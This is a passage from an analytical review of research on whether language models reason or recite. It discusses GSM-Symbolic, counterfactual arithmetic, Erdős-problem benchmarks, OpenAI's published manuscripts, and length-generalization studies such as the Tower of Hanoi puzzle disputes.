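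Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem will still solve it when the names change, so an ideal reasoner's score should hardly vary. That may be right about an ideal reasoner, but a model that makes occasional slips is not necessarily reciting memorized answers. The variation is evidence that the models were unreliable, whatever the cause.

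*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment on 20 of the models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Performance changed significantly for only eight models. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and the change was no longer significant for four of the eight once the researchers accounted for this. Five of the eight showed no significant change under any of four new prompt formats.

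Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that the numbers were still small enough for the models to handle. They checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered problems. The difference grows over several steps. If a problem takes four equations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. This would explain about 2 of the 8 points the model lost, so harder arithmetic probably contributed to the drop but does not account for all of it.

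### Irrelevant details

The drops were much larger when the problems included irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama3-8B and o1-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

This is good evidence of a learned habit, since almost every number in a school problem is needed to solve it. Examples in the prompt did not reliably correct the habit. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave the models eight solved versions of the same question, all without the extra detail, so the context contained every required step. Several models did no better, although some weaker ones improved a lot.

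A model that writes 88 − 5 = 83 has calculated the wrong thing, but it did so from the question, so the mistake is not evidence of a stored answer.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many such details are ambiguous and that models reasonably take them into account. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released this part of their data, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 problems for the post. On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost the same drop as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged the added details to be truly irrelevant in only 117 of the problems. On those, scores fell by at most 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

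The filter may have made the test too easy, because a language model that decides which details are irrelevant will tend to remove the ones that mislead language models. For example, it removed as ambiguous the detail that the items had been on sale for €12 each last month, which a careful pupil would ignore when asked about today's price. With only 117 problems, the test could also miss a drop of a few points. The post still casts doubt on whether the original drops were entirely due to reasoning failures, but a fair test would need people to judge the details.

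### Arithmetic in base 9 and other changed rules

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the method unchanged, so a model can still rely on a method it has practised many times. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) instead changed the rules of familiar tasks, such as by using addition in base 9, which has no digit 9 and writes the number after 8 as 10. To add 36 and 45 in base 9, one first adds 6 and 5 to get eleven, which is one nine and 2 left over. One writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 3 + 4 + 1 to get 8, so the answer is 82. A model that uses ordinary base-10 addition will answer 81.

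According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the study tested GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2 on 11 tasks of this kind. The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, whether or not they wrote out steps. The study also included simpler questions to check whether the models had understood the new rules. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for its lower scores.

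The models still did better than chance in most cases. *Reasoning or Reciting?* interprets this as some general ability, limited by dependence on the usual version of each task. Most people would also add more slowly and make more mistakes in base 9, but that wouldn't show that they only recite sums in base 10. The drop in accuracy is therefore evidence that practice matters, but the models' remaining success is evidence that they can apply a rule from the prompt to problems they have rarely seen.

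### Family trees without family words

Familiar words can also help a model reach an answer without using all the information in the prompt. If a prompt says that Lisa is Alice's sister and Alice is Bob's mother, a model that has learned what "aunt" means can conclude that Lisa is Bob's aunt without a rule in the prompt that defines the word.

Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, removed this help by replacing the names of relations with symbols. The same problem might then give these facts and this rule:

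- e1 has relation r3 to e2.
- e2 has relation r7 to e3.
- If x has relation r3 to y, and y has relation r7 to z, then x has relation r12 to z.

Tang and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on artificial family trees with 26 people and 28 relations to infer. In the version that replaces words with symbols, a model has to conclude that e1 has relation r12 to e3, and it can do so only by applying the rule it is given. Both models did significantly better with ordinary words than with symbols. The researchers conclude that language models rely on associations between words to form a superficial chain of logic.

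Their own experiments suggest that some of the drop may also come from the difficulty of reading unfamiliar text. Replacing the names of people with symbols made little difference, but replacing the relations with random strings such as "lnqgv" seemed to give the models more trouble than replacing them with "r1" and "r2". The ordinary version is also easier because the model already knows the rules. The comparison is good evidence that the score on the ordinary version overstates how well the models used the rules in the prompt. It does not show that the models could not use such rules at all, and those tested date from 2023.

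### Competitions and problems without a published answer

Mathematics olympiads provide new and much harder problems every year. Participants write full proofs, so guessing the final answer earns little credit. *FrontierMath*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems intended for top experts. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes.

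Olympiad problems are new, but their setters know they have a solution, which often uses techniques from earlier competitions. An open problem is a stricter test because nobody has published a solution that a model could have memorized.

People can easily mistake a solved problem for an open one. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed on a website run by another mathematician, Thomas Bloom. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his site only meant he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

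Bloom later helped build a more careful test. He chose difficult, interesting Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, and Epoch AI turned them into a benchmark of 68 statements. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and other set-ups, Astra solved three more. It solved one of the five problems in all six attempts, but two others only once in three attempts. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

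The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a model that solves an open problem can't have reproduced a complete solution from its training data, but it may have combined known techniques in a way that nobody had tried. Even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method. Mathematicians often work like this too, so this possibility raises doubts about how original the result is, not about whether the model worked anything out.

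The paper also describes First Proof, a test that uses problems mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published. In the test's second round, thirty expert referees graded proofs by four AI systems, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. These problems were probably easier than Bloom's, but the systems did not have to write their proofs in Lean.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

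On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. Most of the work came from an unreleased model. According to International Business Times, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The number of manuscripts is therefore not a success rate. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI did not publish the prompts.

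OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that results without a Lean proof may contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

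A Lean proof is much stronger evidence than a manuscript. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about ten earlier results from OpenAI.

Mathematicians and Epoch AI selected and formalised the problems in Epoch AI's benchmark before OpenAI published its manuscripts, so OpenAI did not choose the statements. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many through OpenAI's release. This is the best outside evidence so far that a substantial part of the release is sound, although it covers only a small fraction of the results.

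Unpublished work can also raise doubts about where a solution came from. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Infobae reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Whoever is right, the lack of a published solution does not by itself prove that a model worked without human help.

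### Why the new results do not settle the old question

A valid proof of an open problem is far better evidence of in-context computation than a benchmark score from 2020 or 2022, because there was no published solution to memorize and a proof that passes Lean's checks can't be a lucky guess. But the systems that produced such proofs work very differently from GPT-3 and Minerva.

GPT-3 answered an addition problem in a few passes, without writing any steps. Astra took 15 hours and $218 to solve one of the two problems it solved in Epoch AI's official test, and it could write long chains of thought, run programs, search an offline collection of mathematical papers and hand parts of the work to copies of itself. Its success is evidence about what a model can do with all these resources, but does not show what GPT-3 could do in a few passes or whether GPT-3 learned anything from fifty solved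 examples.

The proof checker also lets a system succeed when most of its attempts are wrong. Minerva often reached the right answer in at least one of its attempts, but a wrong answer won the vote. A system that works in Lean can discard every attempt that fails the check, so it needs to find only one valid proof before its budget runs out.

In 2020 there was not enough evidence to conclude that GPT-3 had learned a general method of addition. The success of later models cannot supply that evidence, and it does not change how Minerva reached its score on MATH.

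Valid proofs of problems that had no published solution are strong evidence that a system trained to predict text can do more than repeat what it has read, at least when it is also trained with reinforcement learning and given tools and a large budget. Some people had argued otherwise, based on the mistakes of early models.

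## Whether performance holds as problems get longer

Solving a new problem can show that a model worked something out, but not that it has a method that works at every size. Longer problems test for such a method directly, because the rule stays the same while the number of steps grows. Success on problems longer than those in training, called length generalization, is therefore good evidence for reading (b), a general procedure. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model also has more chances to make a mistake on a longer problem.

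### How small slips add up

Suppose a system follows the right procedure but occasionally makes a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing n steps correctly is pⁿ.

The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, shows how quickly this number shrinks. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A simple method is to alternate between moving the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

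| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

A system that gets 99.9% of moves right solves the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks and 2% of the time with twelve. This would look like a sudden collapse on a graph, even though the system follows the same correct procedure throughout. A steep fall in accuracy therefore does not, by itself, show that a model has no procedure.

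Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p

A model with 99% accuracy per step can complete a 69-step task about half the time. At the same success rate, 99.9% accuracy allows 693 steps and 99.99% allows 6,931. The last improvement would barely change scores on a test of short problems, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

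The baseline also helps identify failures that slips cannot explain. If the slip rate is constant, accuracy on short problems predicts accuracy on long ones. GPT-3's and Minerva's addition scores fell faster than predicted as the numbers got longer.

### Multiplication, blocks and letter codes

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that ChatGPT and GPT-4 got only 55% and 59% of three-digit multiplications right. To check whether the models lacked training, they trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on written steps did not fix this, nor did continuing to train it long after its accuracy had stopped improving.

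Occasional slips are a poor explanation for this result. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, compared with nine for two three-digit numbers. If a model followed the procedure and got 99% of the three-digit problems right, the same error rate per product would still give it about 98% on the four-digit ones. The experiment is strong evidence that this version of GPT-3 had not learned a general method.

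Dziri and colleagues also broke each problem into sub-calculations and found that those in problems the model got right occurred much more often in the training data than those in problems it got wrong. The researchers conclude that models match pieces of familiar calculations instead of applying the rules systematically. The correlation alone would not establish this, because common sub-calculations may also be easier and people reuse familiar results too, so the failure on larger problems is stronger evidence.

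Some correct answers did not depend on correct steps. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from its fine-tuning, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one mistake in the steps. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had seen many of the products in its original training text. But there are 810,000 such pairs, so the model may instead have computed some answers separately from the steps.

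They also prove that if every step can go wrong and recovery is rare, the chance of a correct final answer falls exponentially as problems get longer. This is also true of a system that follows the right procedure but sometimes makes mistakes, so the proof cannot show that a model lacks the right procedure.

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether a prompt could teach a model a procedure. The task was to stack blocks from a table in a given order. The examples in the prompt used 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems used 3 to 20. The results table gives accuracy over 261 problems for some of the prompts.

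| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Worked examples of a method for any arrangement of blocks | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Worked examples of stacking from the table only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The worked examples helped, but accuracy fell drastically as the stacks grew taller than those in the prompt. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns and did not learn the algorithm. Their figures contradict their other claim, that only the narrowest prompt kept anything close to the full benefit. The more general method helped GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo almost as much as the narrowest prompt did, and helped Claude 3 Opus more.

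They also argue that accumulated errors cannot explain such failures. In another task, models had to simplify long bracketed expressions in which every intermediate result was a single digit. There are only 118 possible steps, and all five models they tested got every one right when asked separately, but GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions. This argument assumes that a step is as easy inside a long expression as it is alone. In a long expression, the model also has to find the right operation and copy everything else correctly, and it can make errors in either.

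The coin-flip task, which asks whether a coin is still heads up, was an exception. GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes with up to four people, and its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 people. A prompt can evidently get a model to follow a very simple procedure for a fairly long series of steps.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The models applied simple operations to strings of letters. For example, a model might shift each letter of BIRD 13 places along the alphabet to get OVEQ, then move the first letter to the end to get VEQO. Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or removing letters to make four. They also failed when a problem needed a different number of operations than the training problems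 did.

Zhao and colleagues describe chain-of-thought reasoning as "a brittle mirage" outside the range of its training data. But when a model has seen only four-letter strings, a rule for four letters fits the data as well as a rule for every length. Ordinary text, by contrast, contains words, lists and calculations of many lengths. The researchers found similar weaknesses in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but only after further training on the same kind of artificial data. Their experiments show that written steps do not guarantee a general procedure, but leave open whether language models ever learn one.

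### Four puzzles that reasoning models failed

The best-known dispute about problem length concerns reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and other models four puzzles at increasing sizes. They collected 25 attempts at each size, mostly with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a program.

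| Puzzle | Task | Where models collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg | Starting at 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
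| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | By 30 blocks |

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on the hardest ones both kinds scored close to zero. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. The models failed at about the same sizes even when the prompt included a solution algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

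Slips can explain much of the Hanoi result. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate, the model would solve 28% of the seven-disk puzzles and 8% of the eight-disk ones, and these are roughly the sizes at which the models began to fail. But a constant rate would also mean solving only 73% of the five-disk puzzles, where the model was nearly perfect. Nor would the first mistake come earlier in larger puzzles, but it did with twelve disks.

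*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) varied the number of moves while keeping the puzzle at ten disks. Models had to give only a certain number of opening moves, and the disks had random labels so that a memorized solution would not work. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. The good fit does not prove that accumulated errors caused the collapse, but it shows that the collapse can be explained without a separate failure of reasoning.

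### Replies to the puzzle results

Most of the objections appear in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus.

One objection is that the models ran out of tokens. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a complete solution for 13 disks would not fit into 64,000 tokens. But the final list of moves for eight disks needs only about 2,550. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks, on the assumption that models would rewrite the whole list after every move. It also gave a figure of five tokens per move, although its formulas used ten. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from their results.

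Lawsen suggests that models may also have stopped early to keep their answers short. In someone else's replication, a model ended its list with "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This could explain some of the shorter chains of thought, and a scoring program would count an unfinished list as a failure. But it doesn't explain the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found early in many solutions. Counting unfinished and incorrect lists separately would show how much each contributed to the failures.

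The objection to River Crossing is correct but changes little. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, so Shojaee and colleagues had wrongly penalised models for not solving it. They now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. Lawsen also claims that models received zero for correctly recognising unsolvable puzzles, but gives no example of a model doing so.

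The models succeed at over 100 moves in the Tower of Hanoi but fail at 11 in River Crossing. This gap may not rule out a general procedure, because the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles, as Lawsen points out. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player who knows the method can find each move immediately, while River Crossing requires a search for a sequence that breaks no rule. Shojaee and colleagues also suggest that the models had seen fewer large River Crossing puzzles in training. If so, familiarity may also partly explain the models' success on the Tower of Hanoi.

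Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy. Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for a firm conclusion. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are also standard textbook examples, so a model could reproduce one from memory. The result shows that models can state the procedure, but the computer running the program makes all 32,767 moves.

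The finding about the supplied algorithm is weaker than it appears. Models had probably already learned the Hanoi algorithm, so another copy in the prompt would add little. In reply to this criticism, Shojaee and colleagues point to Checker Jumping, where supplying an algorithm did not help either. But that algorithm is a search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to work out which moves solve the puzzle. A fairer test would supply a direct strategy, as *LEAD* (2026) does for both puzzles. *LEAD* also requires models to write down the position after every move, which helps distinguish a badly chosen move from one carried out incorrectly.

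Shojaee and colleagues also checked whether random sampling caused the mistakes. When DeepSeek-R1 always chose its most probable token, it failed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random sampling as the cause, but not other slips, because a model can also give the highest probability to a wrong move.

### Following a supplied plan

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure how long models can carry out a plan they don't have to devise. They gave each model a list of common words, each with a number, then named words from the list and asked for the running total. If "river" is 14, "chair" is −30 and "cloud" is 25, and they are named in that order, the totals are 14, −16 and 9. The prompt contains everything the model needs, and every step is equally simple.

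When models were given one word at a time and wrote out no reasoning, most were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first fifteen steps right. Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, even though smaller ones were also nearly perfect on a single step. A model can therefore fail a long task because it doesn't carry out the plan correctly, even when it has the plan and can do each step.

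The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was on step 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text may follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

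Self-conditioning means that errors are not independent, so accuracy can fall faster than pⁿ even if a model follows the right procedure. Very large models handled long, correct histories almost perfectly, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. This did not happen to Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, whose accuracy at step 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers note that these models worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

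Self-conditioning is a less plausible excuse for GPT-3's additions, because GPT-3 wrote only a few tokens per answer.

The researchers then gave models many words at once and looked for the largest number they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, none of the models they tested could manage more than six. With reasoning, the results were much higher:

| Model | Steps in one answer |
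|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If GPT-5's errors were independent, its score would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. This is good evidence that a model can apply a simple rule reliably over a long series. But the numbers could be added in any order, so the task does not strictly require 2,176 sequential operations. Sinha and colleagues also caution that success on this task does not guarantee success on practical tasks, where the right action is less obvious.

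### Newer models still have a limit

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) used nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, to test models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. It again reports a sharp collapse in performance as the required solution gets longer, and attributes it to mistakes that compound with each extra disk.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested frontier models on circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, they solved about 1% of the deepest problems. When they could write and run code, they solved 88%, even with failed requests counted as wrong answers. The models could evidently turn the problem into a program, but they could not reliably do the same calculation in text.

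*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests discovery tasks in which later stages can depend on earlier results. A strong current model solved most short tasks but only 8 of 14 with eight stages, while a reference solver completed 13. On three kinds of longer task, with 13 to 20 stages, GPT-6.1 Sol solved at most 2 of 8. These results show that current models still have difficulty with longer tasks. They are only weak evidence about whether the model could follow a known procedure for that long, because the samples are small and the tasks require planning and experiments as well as applying a fixed rule.

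### A million moves, one call at a time

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. An outside program prompted the model for one move at a time, so no model wrote out the whole solution. Each prompt gave only the information needed for that move. The model returned the move and the new position, which the program used for the next prompt.

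The program also collected several answers for each move and accepted one when it was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and all wrong answers are the same, this procedure picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

A model that gets 99% of single moves right would have practically no chance of completing a million moves without voting. If it sampled each move repeatedly until one answer led by three votes, the chance of a perfect solution would be 34%, and with a lead of four votes it would be 99%. Voting on complete solutions, as Minerva's developers did, would not help here, because practically none of the solutions would be correct.

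As with Minerva's voting, the method works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one, but here this must hold at every step. To reduce shared mistakes, the program also discarded answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues report that fairly small models without special training in reasoning were enough.

The table divides up the work for three ways of solving the puzzle.

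| Work | Model lists every move | Model writes a program | One call per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the task into steps | Model | Model | Researchers |
| Working out each move | Model | Computer | Model |
| Remembering the position | Model, in its own text | Computer | Outside program |
| Correcting slips | Model | Not needed if the program is right | Outside program |

A solution with 20 disks passes through more than a million different positions, and the right move had to win the vote in every one. Memorization of these positions is unlikely to explain this, so the result is good evidence for reading (a), that the model works out individual moves by a calculation specific to the input.

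But running a general procedure also requires repeating the steps, keeping track of the current position and stopping at the right time. Here the outside program did all three, and the researchers had divided the task into steps in advance. The million correct moves therefore show that the whole system could run the procedure, but not that the model could do so alone. GPT-5's running totals are better evidence of a model running a procedure alone, because GPT-5 had to keep its own place through as many as 2,176 steps.
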